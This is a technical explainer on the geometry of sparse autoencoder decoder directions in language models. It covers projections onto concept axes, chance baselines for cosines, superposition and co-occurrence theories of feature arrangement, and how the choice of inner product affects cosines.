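# The geometry of sparse autoencoder decoder directions, and what projecting features onto a concept axis shows

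## What a decoder direction is and what a projection measures

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites that activity, long lists of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction belongs to one unit of the SAE, called a feature, and many features respond to something a person can name, such as a famous bridge, a programming error or text in Arabic script. Researchers also interpret the angles between directions, usually by choosing a direction for a concept, such as warmth or goodness, and measuring how far a feature's direction points along it. Whether the resulting number is informative about the feature depends on how the SAE learned the feature's direction and on what kind of claim the number is meant to support.

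### Activations, directions and superposition

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. In each layer, an attention block, which moves information between tokens, adds its output to this vector, and then a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately, adds its own (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods). An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token. It has 2,048 numbers in the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 5,120 in Qwen3.5-27B, according to *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a public release of sparse autoencoders for Qwen models.

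Every block adds to the stream, so an activation is a sum of contributions, and interpreting it means splitting it into parts that people can understand. Single coordinates are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), in which the AI company Anthropic applied SAEs to its model Claude 3 Sonnet, starts from two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis says that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space, so that more of the concept means a longer step in that direction. The superposition hypothesis says that the network stores more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles.

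Superposition causes interference between concepts. A space of 2,048 dimensions holds only 2,048 directions at right angles to each other, so a model with more concepts than that must let some of them overlap. Suppose one unit of concept A also registers as a tenth of a unit along the direction for concept B. Ten units of A then look like one unit of B. These errors stay small as long as few concepts are present at once. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) makes that condition part of the hypothesis, under which the directions are the same for all inputs but each input uses only a sparse subset of them. The paper adds that an SAE could be useful even if the hypothesis were false for some of the model's computation.

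### How an SAE learns its directions

Write x for an activation. The encoder of the SAE gives feature i a strength

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

where eᵢ is the feature's encoder direction, cᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is another learned offset and dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, a vector of length one. All the decoder directions together make up the dictionary. Training adjusts the directions and offsets so as to make the following loss small on average over a large number of activations:

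L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. Minimizing it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, stops the encoder from producing sparse codes that fail to preserve the original activation. The other term is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Ideally the penalty would depend on the number of active features, but that count is not differentiable, so the standard method penalizes the sum of their strengths.

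Suppose an SAE has one feature, the activation has length t along that feature's decoder direction, and the SAE gives the feature strength f. The loss is (t − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = t − λ/2, or at f = 0 if that value is negative. The penalty λf therefore produces sparsity by setting the strength to zero when t is below λ/2, but it also lowers every nonzero strength by λ/2. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this side effect shrinkage and illustrate it with t = 1 and λ = 1, where the SAE reconstructs 1/2 instead of 1. Shrinkage mostly affects the strengths, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found that rescaling them afterwards does not fully correct the problem, because the penalty can also make the decoder directions worse.

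The decoder vectors need a fixed length for a related reason. Otherwise, the SAE could reduce the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder vector, without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues hold the length at one. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector, and scale the vectors to length one afterwards. Either way, the final decoder vectors differ only in direction. Some newer SAEs have no penalty on strengths. Those in *Qwen-Scope* instead keep only the 50 or 100 largest strengths for each activation and set the rest to zero.

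Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. These dead features still have decoder directions, so a ranking of the whole dictionary along some axis would include them unless they are filtered out.

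The loss has no term for meaning or for how the directions should lie relative to one another. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering the model's actual structure is a separate goal. Any interpretable arrangement of the dictionary must come from the activations or arise as a by-product of training.

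### Detecting and writing

Each feature has an encoder direction and a decoder direction. The encoder direction determines which activations switch the feature on. The decoder direction, dᵢ, determines how the feature changes the reconstruction. By the decoder equation, if the strength of feature i increases by one and nothing else changes, the reconstruction moves by dᵢ. Researchers therefore read the decoder direction as what the feature "writes" into the residual stream. This wording is slightly loose, since the SAE is not part of the language model and nothing in the model performs this addition. It is literally true only when an experimenter edits an activation along dᵢ.

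The encoder direction that detects a feature can differ from the decoder direction that defines it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used the same weights for both, on the ground that the two directions should be the same or very similar. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which studied the neurons inside a feed-forward block of a one-layer transformer rather than the residual stream, let the weights differ. It found that features with similar decoder directions had less similar encoder directions, as with several features for different kinds of base64 text, which encodes data as strings of letters and digits.

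A two-dimensional example shows why the encoder direction tilts away from the decoder direction. Let concept A have the direction (1, 0) and concept B the direction (0.6, 0.8). An encoder that used (1, 0) to detect A would output 0.6 for one unit of B, even with no A present. The encoder direction (0.8, −0.6) gives 0.8 for a unit of A and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 for a unit of B. The decoder must still use (1, 0) to reconstruct A, because that is A's direction. With thousands of overlapping concepts, no encoder direction can cancel all the others, but training still favours a tilt that reduces their interference.

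The difference between a feature's encoder and decoder directions varies across SAEs. In a replication published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, the median cosine between the two was only 0.5, where 1 would mean that they coincide. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, report close alignment in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They also compared encoder directions with the vectors a model uses for input tokens, and decoder directions with the vectors it uses to score possible next tokens. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder directions of early-layer features often matched a coherent group of tokens, but their decoder directions almost never did. By the last layer, the decoder directions of more than half of the features matched such a group. The decoder direction of an early feature in that model may therefore not show which words the feature recognises.

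### Labels, and what people do with features

An SAE produces features without names, so researchers usually label a feature by collecting passages in which it is strong and asking a language model to summarise what the passages share. Cunningham and colleagues scored such labels by having a language model use them to predict each feature's strength on other passages, then correlating the predictions with the real values. A label that reads well may still be close to useless. For the first five features of one dictionary, the scores ran from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for a label that combined the number 5 with personal names.

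A label of this kind describes when a feature activates, which the encoder determines, whereas a projection normally uses the decoder direction. Checking projections against labels therefore compares what a feature writes with what it detects, and a mismatch could come from the encoder, the decoder or a poor label. Liu and Deng object more generally that labels drawn from activating text are correlational and cannot show what would change in the model if the feature were absent.

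Developers nevertheless use features in practice. In 2026 the Qwen Team used its SAEs to steer outputs, find redundant questions in benchmarks, classify toxic text in several languages, generate safety training data, and guide fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In one case, a model drifted into Chinese while answering an English prompt. The team ranked the features by how strongly they activated on the faulty answer, found one for Chinese text, and suppressed it, after which the model answered in English. *Tree SAE* (2026) also lists model diffing, which compares the features of related models, and circuit tracing, which follows a computation from feature to feature. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SAEs as particularly effective for tracking how features shift across stages of training.

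### Projection and the concept axis

The projection of a vector v on a direction u of length one is their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It gives the signed distance that v extends along u. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (right angles) to 1 (same direction). Decoder directions have length one, so a decoder direction's projection on u equals its cosine similarity with u.

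The direction u can come from two places. The simpler option is to find a feature whose label or behaviour fits the concept and use its decoder direction. Liu and Deng show a feature from layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B whose decoder direction favours next tokens such as "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "coldest", and another that favours "positive", "favorable" and "prosperous". The first could serve as a concept direction for cold and the second for good. But this method requires the dictionary to contain the right feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. A concept may also be spread over several features, or a more specialised feature may absorb part of it, and then no single decoder direction represents the whole concept.

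The alternative is to build a concept axis from pairs of opposite words. Let v(p) be the word vector of p, taken from the token embeddings or from activations on prompts about the word. For n pairs of words, pₖ at one end and qₖ at the other, the axis is

a = (1/n) Σₖ [v(pₖ) − v(qₖ)], and u = a / ‖a‖

Subtraction removes what the two words in a pair have in common (both "hot" and "cold" are short English adjectives), and averaging weakens differences specific to one pair. For example, using made-up vectors with three coordinates, if hot − cold is (0.7, 0.7, 0.2) and warm − cool is (0.5, 0.9, −0.2), the average is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third coordinate cancels because its values in the two pairs are opposite. However, averaging doesn't remove other differences that are consistent between the two word lists. If the warm words were also more informal, the axis would reflect informality as well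 as warmth.

The vector u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) has length one, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Four decoder directions then have these projections on it:

| Decoder direction | Calculation | Projection on u | Share of squared length on u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 × 0.8 | 0.8 | 64% |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 × 0.6 | 0.6 | 36% |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 × 0 | 0 | 0% |
| (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.6 × 0.6 | −0.36 | 13% |

The features (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) both score high on warmth even though they are at right angles to each other, so two features can score high on the same axis without being otherwise similar. The negative value for (−0.6, 0, 0.8) means that the feature writes towards the cold end. We can read it this way because the axis has two named ends. If u were the decoder direction of a single "warm" feature, a projection of −0.36 would only mean "away from warm", because the strength of a feature never falls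 below zero and the SAE has no label for the reverse direction.

The last column of the table follows from the Pythagorean theorem. Any vector v of length one splits into a part along u, of length v · u, and a remainder at right angles to u, and the squares of the two lengths add up to one. At a cosine of 0.3, which is an angle of about 73 degrees, 9% of the squared length (0.3² = 0.09) lies along the axis and 91% lies at right angles to it. A cosine of 0.3 may still be far above chance, because unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions usually have cosines very close to zero. It can support the claim that a feature is more aligned with the warmth axis than chance would predict, but not that the feature is mostly about warmth.

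Projections of features also add up to projections of activations. Applying u to the decoder equation gives

x̂ · u = b · u + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) (dᵢ · u)

so each feature moves the reconstruction along the axis by its strength times its projection. At strength 10, the feature (−0.6, 0, 0.8) moves it 3.6 units towards cold, while (0, 1, 0) at strength 2 moves it only 1.6 units towards warm. A ranking of features by projection alone ignores strength, and may put at the top a feature that hardly ever contributes much.

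All of this assumes that v and u come from the same space. Qwen-Scope has a separate SAE for every layer, and a concept's direction may differ between layers. Interpreting the dot product of a layer-20 decoder direction with an axis made from token embeddings requires an argument that the two spaces correspond.

### Alignment, meaning and cause

Suppose that a feature's decoder direction has a projection of 0.6 on a warmth axis. This calculation is enough to show that the two vectors are aligned, which is a claim about geometry. It does not show that the feature has something to do with warmth, which is a claim about meaning, or that later layers pick up what the feature writes along the axis and act on it, which is a claim about cause.

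The two-dimensional example above shows that a feature's decoder direction can align with a concept that does not activate the feature. Let concept B be warmth, with direction (0.6, 0.8). The feature for concept A has decoder direction (1, 0), so its projection on warmth is 0.6. Its encoder direction, (0.8, −0.6), is orthogonal to warmth, so warmth on its own has no effect on the feature's activation. The alignment exists because the two concepts share a space with too few dimensions to keep all concepts orthogonal. Some overlap of this sort is unavoidable under superposition, so the angle between two directions cannot by itself show whether their concepts are related.

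Testing what a feature means requires looking at inputs. Templeton and colleagues did this with a feature that became active on a misspelt variable name in Python. It also responded to similar bugs in C and Scheme, to division by zero and to invalid function inputs, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose, which ruled out the simpler label "typo". Lamsiyah and colleagues grade this type of evidence as weak if the label rests on selected examples, and as moderate if the label predicts the feature's activity on unseen examples, both positive and negative. Stronger evidence has to separate the feature from others like it, and no grade in their scheme uses the angle between two vectors as evidence.

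Showing that a feature causes a behaviour requires an intervention. Templeton and colleagues did not treat their tests on bugs as evidence about behaviour, so they ran separate experiments. When they forced the code-error feature to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message. This operation, called steering, replaces an activation h with h + αd, where α sets the strength. The reverse operation, ablation, sets a feature's strength to zero, which amounts to subtracting fᵢ(x) dᵢ from the residual stream. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) similarly distinguishes what a unit can read and write, which its weights determine, from which of those possibilities the model used on a particular input.

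A decoder direction's alignment with another vector can be a good indication of the feature's causal effect when the model itself uses that vector. Liu and Deng took features whose decoder directions lined up with the output vectors of a coherent set of tokens, ablated them in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the change in the score of the best-matching token. As a control, they ablated an unaligned feature from the same layer that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of equal length. The aligned feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, with median changes of 0.8 to 7.1 for aligned features and 0.02 to 0.13 for controls. This is strong evidence, but for a special case. A transformer multiplies its final activation by those output vectors to choose the next token, so a feature aligned with them can affect the output directly.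 No part of the model is known to multiply anything by an axis that a researcher has averaged from opposite words.

An intervention can succeed along a direction that the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an example published by Makelov and others in 2024, which can be reduced to two coordinates. The first coordinate tracks warmth, but later layers ignore it. The second controls the output, but it is always zero on ordinary text. Warm text therefore gives the activation (1, 0) and cold text gives (−1, 0). The direction (0.71, 0.71) separates them perfectly, with projections of 0.71 and −0.71. Replacing a cold activation's value along that direction with the warm value adds (1, 1) and yields (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is no longer zero, although the model never used that coordinate on ordinary text. Conversely, ablating a feature that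 a model does use may change nothing if the model carries the same information along several paths.

Ablating a feature removes everything it writes, including the part that lies off the concept axis. If the feature has a cosine of 0.3 with the axis, that part accounts for 91% of its squared length, and any effect of the ablation could come from it. A test of the axis itself would subtract only the component along the axis, fᵢ(x) (dᵢ · u) u, and compare the effect with that of subtracting an equally long component of the same feature in another direction.

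## What arrangement theory predicts

A cosine of 0.1 between a feature and a concept axis may be meaningful or due to chance, depending on what cosines a dictionary with no arrangement would produce. Theories of feature arrangement give reasons to expect larger cosines than chance would produce, but they differ on what the excess means.

### Cosines between random directions

Let u be a unit vector along a fixed axis in d dimensions, and let v be a random unit vector, with every direction equally likely. If we rotate the space so that u = (1, 0, …, 0), the cosine between u and v is the first coordinate of v. This coordinate is distributed symmetrically about 0, so its mean is 0. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same mean, so each averages 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d.

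Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has d = 2,304, so the cosines have a standard deviation of 1/48, or about 0.021. One widely used SAE for the model has 16,384 features. With this many dimensions, the cosines are nearly normally distributed, so the highest of 16,384 lies about four standard deviations above the mean. Ranking 16,384 random directions along a warmth axis would therefore give a top cosine of about 0.08, a bottom cosine of about −0.08, and about twenty features above 0.063. If those twenty features had labels, a sympathetic reader could probably find a few that sounded warm, even though the directions were random.

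The chance maximum grows with the size of the search:

| What the researcher compares | Number of cosines | Highest cosine expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| All features with one axis | 16,384 | 0.08 |
| All features with 100 unrelated axes | 1.6 million | 0.10 |
| Every feature with every other | 134 million | 0.12 |

A smaller cosine is notable if the researcher picked the feature before looking at the numbers. A cosine of 0.05 would be fairly surprising for such a feature, since a value that high occurs by chance less than 1% of the time, but about 130 features in the random ranking would exceed 0.05.

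These figures assume that the directions spread evenly over all 2,304 dimensions. If the features and the axis lay in a subspace of only 256 dimensions, the standard deviation would be 1/16 and the top of the random ranking would reach about 0.24. A component common to all features would instead shift every projection. If every decoder direction had a cosine of 0.2 with some shared direction, and the axis had a cosine of 0.3 with it, the shift would be 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or about three standard deviations in 2,304 dimensions, even if no feature had more to do with warmth than any other. A fairer null for a real dictionary would draw random vectors with the same mean and covariance as its decoder directions.

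### Features that occur together

The directions of real features are not random, and the first detailed account of how a network arranges them came from experiments on very small networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built inputs from features they defined, so they knew the true features. Their network compresses n features x into m numbers Wx, with m smaller than n, and reconstructs them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Column i of W is the network's actual direction for feature i, which an SAE could only estimate.

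With five unrelated features and two dimensions, the arrangement depended on sparsity. When all features were usually active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a regular pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, far above what chance would produce in thousands of dimensions. Because the inputs were independent, this similarity reflects no relation between the features.

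Elhage and colleagues then made some features occur together and others exclude each other. Features that never occurred together tended to end up in opposite directions. This works because, if A is active at strength 1 and B points the opposite way, the reading for B is −1, which the ReLU turns into the correct value, zero. Opposite directions would not work well for two features that always occur together, since they would cancel out. The network instead put correlated features at right angles when it had enough dimensions. In a network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features, the features within each set were almost orthogonal to one another, and the overlaps were between features from different sets. Three correlated pairs in two dimensions formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. When the features were active more often, the network merged each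 pair into a single direction, (a + b)/√2.

Two features that always occur together may thus be orthogonal (a cosine of 0), be neighbours in a hexagon (a cosine of 0.5), or share one direction, depending on how much room the network has. A negative cosine is just as ambiguous. A feature for Arabic script could point away from a feature for Python errors because the two rarely share a context, even though their meanings are not opposite. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

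One obvious gap was the data. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced the invented features with 10,000 common words from Wikipedia text. Each input records which of these words occur in a block of twenty lines or paragraphs, and the autoencoder has the same form as in 2022. Its reconstruction of word i is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

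where wᵢ is the direction for word i and fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise. The sum is the interference from other words. In the earlier picture it is noise, to be kept small by geometry or filtered out by the ReLU. But if "December" is present, "Christmas" is more likely to be present too, so a positive dot product between their directions pushes the reconstruction the right way. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

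The effect was large for some words. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members were too rare to get nearly independent directions. The autoencoder reconstructed these words very poorly when they appeared alone, but explained more than half of their variance when they appeared in their usual context. For "Beatles", the context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained the word.

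The theory also predicts when related words should cluster. Filtering interference requires every direction to have a length of about one, so the squared lengths of n directions add up to about n. If the words are stored through the m main patterns of co-occurrence, the total only needs to be m. Weight decay, a standard training penalty on squared weights, therefore favours storing words through these patterns, and so does a tight bottleneck. Prieto and colleagues found clusters of related words with 200 dimensions and weaker clusters with 800. When they added weight decay at 800 dimensions, the clusters were clear again. With twelve synthetic features and twelve dimensions, the structure disappeared and all the features became orthogonal.

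Correlated features tended to be at right angles in Elhage and colleagues' experiments, but they cluster in those of Prieto and colleagues, who attribute the difference to the data. In the 2022 experiments, no small set of patterns accounted for most of the variance, so compressing the features into a few patterns would have made the members of a correlated pair indistinguishable. Text has many overlapping correlations that a few patterns summarise fairly well. A language model is closer to the second case, although Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder is still a toy model with one layer and the same weights for encoding and decoding.

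The theory predicts above-chance cosines with a warmth axis, but only partly because of what the features mean. Features for scarves and fireplaces could lie towards the cold end because people write about them in winter, even though both keep people warm. Aligned directions would then be evidence of shared contexts.

Co-occurrence does not account for every arrangement; some exist because the network computes with them. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to say in which compass direction one American city lies from another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the inputs contained no correlations to copy. The network still developed directions for the two map coordinates, and a linear readout fitted to these directions on some cities could locate others (R² of 0.98). Replacing everything outside these directions with its mean lowered accuracy only from 98% to 93%, while removing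 the directions lowered it to 22%.

### Categories and their members

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, predict the exact form that a relation such as "a bird is an animal" should take. If a is the vector for "animal" and b is the vector for "bird", then b = a + r, where r is whatever sets birds apart from other animals, and they predict that a · r = 0. Theories of co-occurrence predict little about the form of such relations.

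*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) describes the argument behind this prediction. Steering with a concept vector should make the model more likely to express that concept without affecting unrelated concepts. Adding a vector r that steers from "fish" to "bird" should therefore change the kind of animal in the output but not the chance that the output is about an animal. If a · h measures how strongly an activation h represents "animal", adding r to h changes that measure by a · r, so a · r must be zero.

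The refinement is at a right angle to the category, so the category and its member still point in similar directions. Let "animal" be a = (1, 0, 0), "bird" be (1, 0.8, 0) and "owl" be (1, 0.8, 0.6). All three have a dot product of 1 with a. But decoder directions are scaled to length one, and after scaling, the dot product with "animal" is the cosine, which is 0.78 for "bird" and 0.71 for "owl". A ranking of features along "animal" would therefore place owls below birds, although owls are just as much animals. If "fish" is (1, −0.8, 0), the axis from fish to bird is (0, 1, 0), and "animal" projects to zero on it.

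For a category such as kinds of animal, Park and colleagues predict that the members' vectors form a simplex, which is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four. They prove this on the condition that for every way of dividing probability among the members, some vector makes the model divide it that way. Other theorists reached similar shapes through work on classification networks. These networks tend towards a simplex of classes in their final layer, and later work extended the result to next-token prediction, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026).

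Park and colleagues tested their predictions on 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by "is a" relations. They used the vectors that Google's Gemma model uses to score possible next tokens, rather than SAE features. Their results agreed with the theory. However, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues obtained similar results from random data and called the right angles and polytopes "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

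Right angles can arise even when the word vectors carry no meaning. Suppose that a concept's vector is the plain average of its words' vectors, and give four animal words random vectors, which are almost orthogonal in thousands of dimensions. If we treat these vectors as coordinate axes, "animal" is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and if two of the words are birds, "bird" is (½, ½, 0, 0). The difference, (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), has a dot product of zero with "animal" because the bird words are also part of the animal average. With a wrong parent made from four other random words, the cosine is −0.58, so comparing true parents with wrong ones would make the true parents look special even though the vectors are random. Park and colleagues' estimator is more elaborate than a plain average, but their test needs a control that uses random word vectors. The simplices are even easier to get, since any four points that do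 not lie in one plane form a tetrahedron.

Nava and Wyart take a third position, that the hierarchical geometry is real but needs no mechanism devoted to hierarchy. They measured how much more often two words occur near each other than their separate frequencies would suggest. This excess falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps k between the words in WordNet, with a fitted curve of 1.967 × e^(−1.235k). In idealised word embeddings whose dot products equal the values on this curve, the cosine is 0.29 between a word and its parent and 0.08 between two children of the same parent.

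They also proved that the main directions of variation in such embeddings divide a category tree from coarse to fine. In their example, the leading direction is roughly constant over the tree, the next separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They compared this prediction with Gemma 2B's output vectors on thousands of small trees of 15 words each, and found much better agreement than with shuffled words. This is better evidence than the right angles, since random vectors would not be expected to separate plants from animals first. The same co-occurrence model, which contains no language model, also reproduced the near-orthogonality that Park and colleagues reported.

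None of these tests shows that the decoder directions of a middle-layer SAE have the same geometry. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method covers only the output vectors and only single-token concepts, which excludes cases such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player.

### What a list of labelled features leaves out

If placement can follow from co-occurrence, category structure or the needs of a computation, then a list of features with good labels may leave out something that matters. Jake Mendel develops this objection in an essay for Apollo Research, *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that SAEs reconstruct activations perfectly and that every label is accurate. His argument then has four premises:

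1. Someone who understands an activation space can explain it in concepts they understand, well enough for another person to build a space that works equally well.
2. The superposition account supplies a list of labelled features, says that activations are sums of their vectors, and treats the placement of the vectors as arbitrary, or at most as fixed by the correlations between features.
3. Placement carries further information, so a copy with the same features active on the same inputs, but with their vectors in other places, would be less usable by a model.
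4. Handing over the decoder matrix does not repair the explanation, because nobody understands the information in it.

The superposition account therefore does not explain the activation space. The argument is valid, and most disagreement will be about the placement of features. Mendel cites three observations: features for the days of the week lie in order on a circle, two-dimensional maps of whole dictionaries show rich structure, and a larger SAE often replaces one feature with several more specific ones nearby.

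These observations show that dictionaries have structure, but it is less clear whether that structure goes beyond correlations. Co-occurrence alone produced the clusters that Prieto and colleagues found, as well as an ordered circle of months. Mendel would presumably reply that a table of correlations between millions of features is hardly an explanation; he says he is unsure whether it counts as something he understands. The city network supports him more directly, since there were no correlations for its layout to reflect and the network depended on that layout.

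The placement of features can also be informative without the model using it. Moving features in a trained model would break it, but only because later layers are fitted to the old positions. Mendel doesn't report a proper test, which would let the later layers adapt to the new placement and then measure whether the model performs worse.

He also sketches an alternative in which features are not the basic units. If the distance between two sentences in a space equals their difference in meaning, a sentence about blue boats lies near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about boats, so the space contains overlapping clusters. If training an SAE resembles clustering, the SAE would find a "blue" feature and a "boat" feature and reconstruct the space well, even though the space was not built from them. The features would result from a structure that some other theory describes.

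His argument against labelled lists still holds under this alternative, since the placement of the features would reflect the underlying space. But the alternative weakens an assumption he shares with his opponents for most of the essay, that there is a definite set of features whose placement needs explaining. A high projection on a warmth axis would still show where a cluster of activations lies, but it would no longer describe a variable the model stores.

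The two pictures predict different results for larger dictionaries. If a model has a fixed set of features, a big enough SAE should recover them and then stop finding new ones, whereas clusters can be divided again and again. Leask and others reported in 2025 that larger SAEs contain features missing from smaller ones, and also features that split into combinations of the smaller SAE's features. This somewhat favours the cluster picture. But in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) calls the case preliminary because it rests on two SAEs, and an imperfect training objective could produce the same pattern even if a fixed set existed. Mendel himself accepts that better reconstructions and labels would make it more likely that features are the right units.

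### Whether a feature has meaning apart from the rest

Grindrod approaches the same problem from the philosophy of language. Holism about meaning is the view that words get their meaning from their relations to other words. Models that place words by similarity fit this view well. SAEs seem to support a rival view, in which the meaning of "king" is a sum of parts such as masculine, royal and leader.

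His first objection is that reconstruction does not reveal parts of meaning. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be interchangeable, and one could rebuild the words from a stock of them, but the columns would have nothing to do with what the words mean. Unlike the columns, SAE features can be interpreted, but he doubts that they are basic. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, one SAE had four noticeably active features: one for forms of "grow", one for "-ing" endings, one for words that predict "me" or "myself", and one for verbs about the body. The first captures most of the meaning, and it is hardly simpler than the word itself. A random sample of features from Gemma 2 2B included ones for roofing materials and air conditioning systems.

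Grindrod concludes that a feature is a unit of meaning on a par with a word. A dictionary of separately labelled features implies atomism, the view that each item would mean the same if the others did not exist. He would instead put features and words into one network, where the strength of a connection represents similarity in meaning. Only the relations matter, so two spaces with different dimensions could represent the same meanings.

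Arrangement theory holds that a feature has no meaning apart from the other features, which makes its projection on a concept axis easy to interpret. For a decoder direction d and an axis made from the words "warm" and "cold", d · (warm − cold) = d · warm − d · cold. Up to the scaling of the axis, the projection measures how much closer the feature is to "warm" than to "cold", and holism says that meaning consists of relations of this kind.

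One objection to this view is that a continuous space seems to contain infinitely many features, since another direction lies between any two, and they could not all be nodes in a network. Grindrod answers that nobody expects a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, so meaning must be at least partly discrete. This answer rests on intuition rather than measurement. He also limits his claim to the picture of meaning drawn from language models, which may not hold for human language. His argument gives a reason to interpret features by their relations to one another, but no evidence that cosine is the right measure of those relations.

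### Why a cosine depends on the inner product

An inner product is a rule that assigns a number to each pair of vectors and so defines lengths and angles. The dot product is one of many such rules, and a network may work equally well under another. Elhage and colleagues note that applying any invertible matrix M to a word embedding and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow gives an identical model in different coordinates.

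If M is a rotation, all cosines stay the same, but a shear changes them. Suppose features A and B have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0, and the next layer detects them with the same two vectors. The shear that sends (x, y) to (x + y, y) leaves A at (1, 0) and moves B to (1, 1). Their cosine is now 1/√2, or about 0.71, so two unrelated features look closely aligned. The next layer's outputs stay the same if the detector for A changes to (1, −1) and the detector for B stays at (0, 1). The detector for A then gives 1 on A and 1 − 1 = 0 on B, and the detector for B gives 0 on A and 1 on B.

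The final step of a language model has this freedom. It gives token y a probability proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)), where λ is the last activation and γ(y) is the token's output vector. Only the dot products between the two kinds of vector matter, so any M applied to the output vectors can be undone on the activations. In 2024, Park, Choe and Veitch proposed choosing the inner product by a rule about concepts: two concepts that can vary independently, such as language and grammatical gender, should be orthogonal. They called it the causal inner product. In practice, researchers estimate it for output vectors as

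⟨p, q⟩ = pᵀ Σ⁻¹ q

where Σ is the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. Nava and Wyart apply it by "whitening" the vectors: they subtract the mean, multiply by Σ^(−1/2), and take ordinary dot products afterwards.

This quantity does not change under a shear, because Σ changes along with the vectors. If Σ was the identity matrix in the example above, the shear turns it into the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), whose inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The new inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is then 0, as it was before the shear. The claim that Σ⁻¹ makes independent concepts orthogonal still needs empirical support, because this invariance does not prove it. Nava and Wyart's conclusions about hierarchy were similar with and without whitening.

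The formula must change for decoder directions because they are added to activations and are not output vectors. At the last layer, the corresponding inner product of two decoder directions p and q is pᵀ Σ q. It is large when both directions raise the scores of the same tokens and lower the scores of the same other tokens. Earlier layers feed many blocks with different weights, and no single matrix is known to define the corresponding inner product for them.

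Normalisation layers give real transformers less freedom than these examples suggest. Before each block, a typical model divides the residual stream activation by a multiple of its Euclidean length, √(h₁² + … + h_d²). Unlike a rotation, a shear can change that length. In the example, the shear lengthens B from 1 to 1.41 and leaves A unchanged, so normalisation would weaken B relative to A. The scaling factor depends on the input, so no fixed change to the next layer's weights can undo its effect exactly. Some normalisation layers also subtract the mean of the coordinates, which further restricts the rotations allowed.

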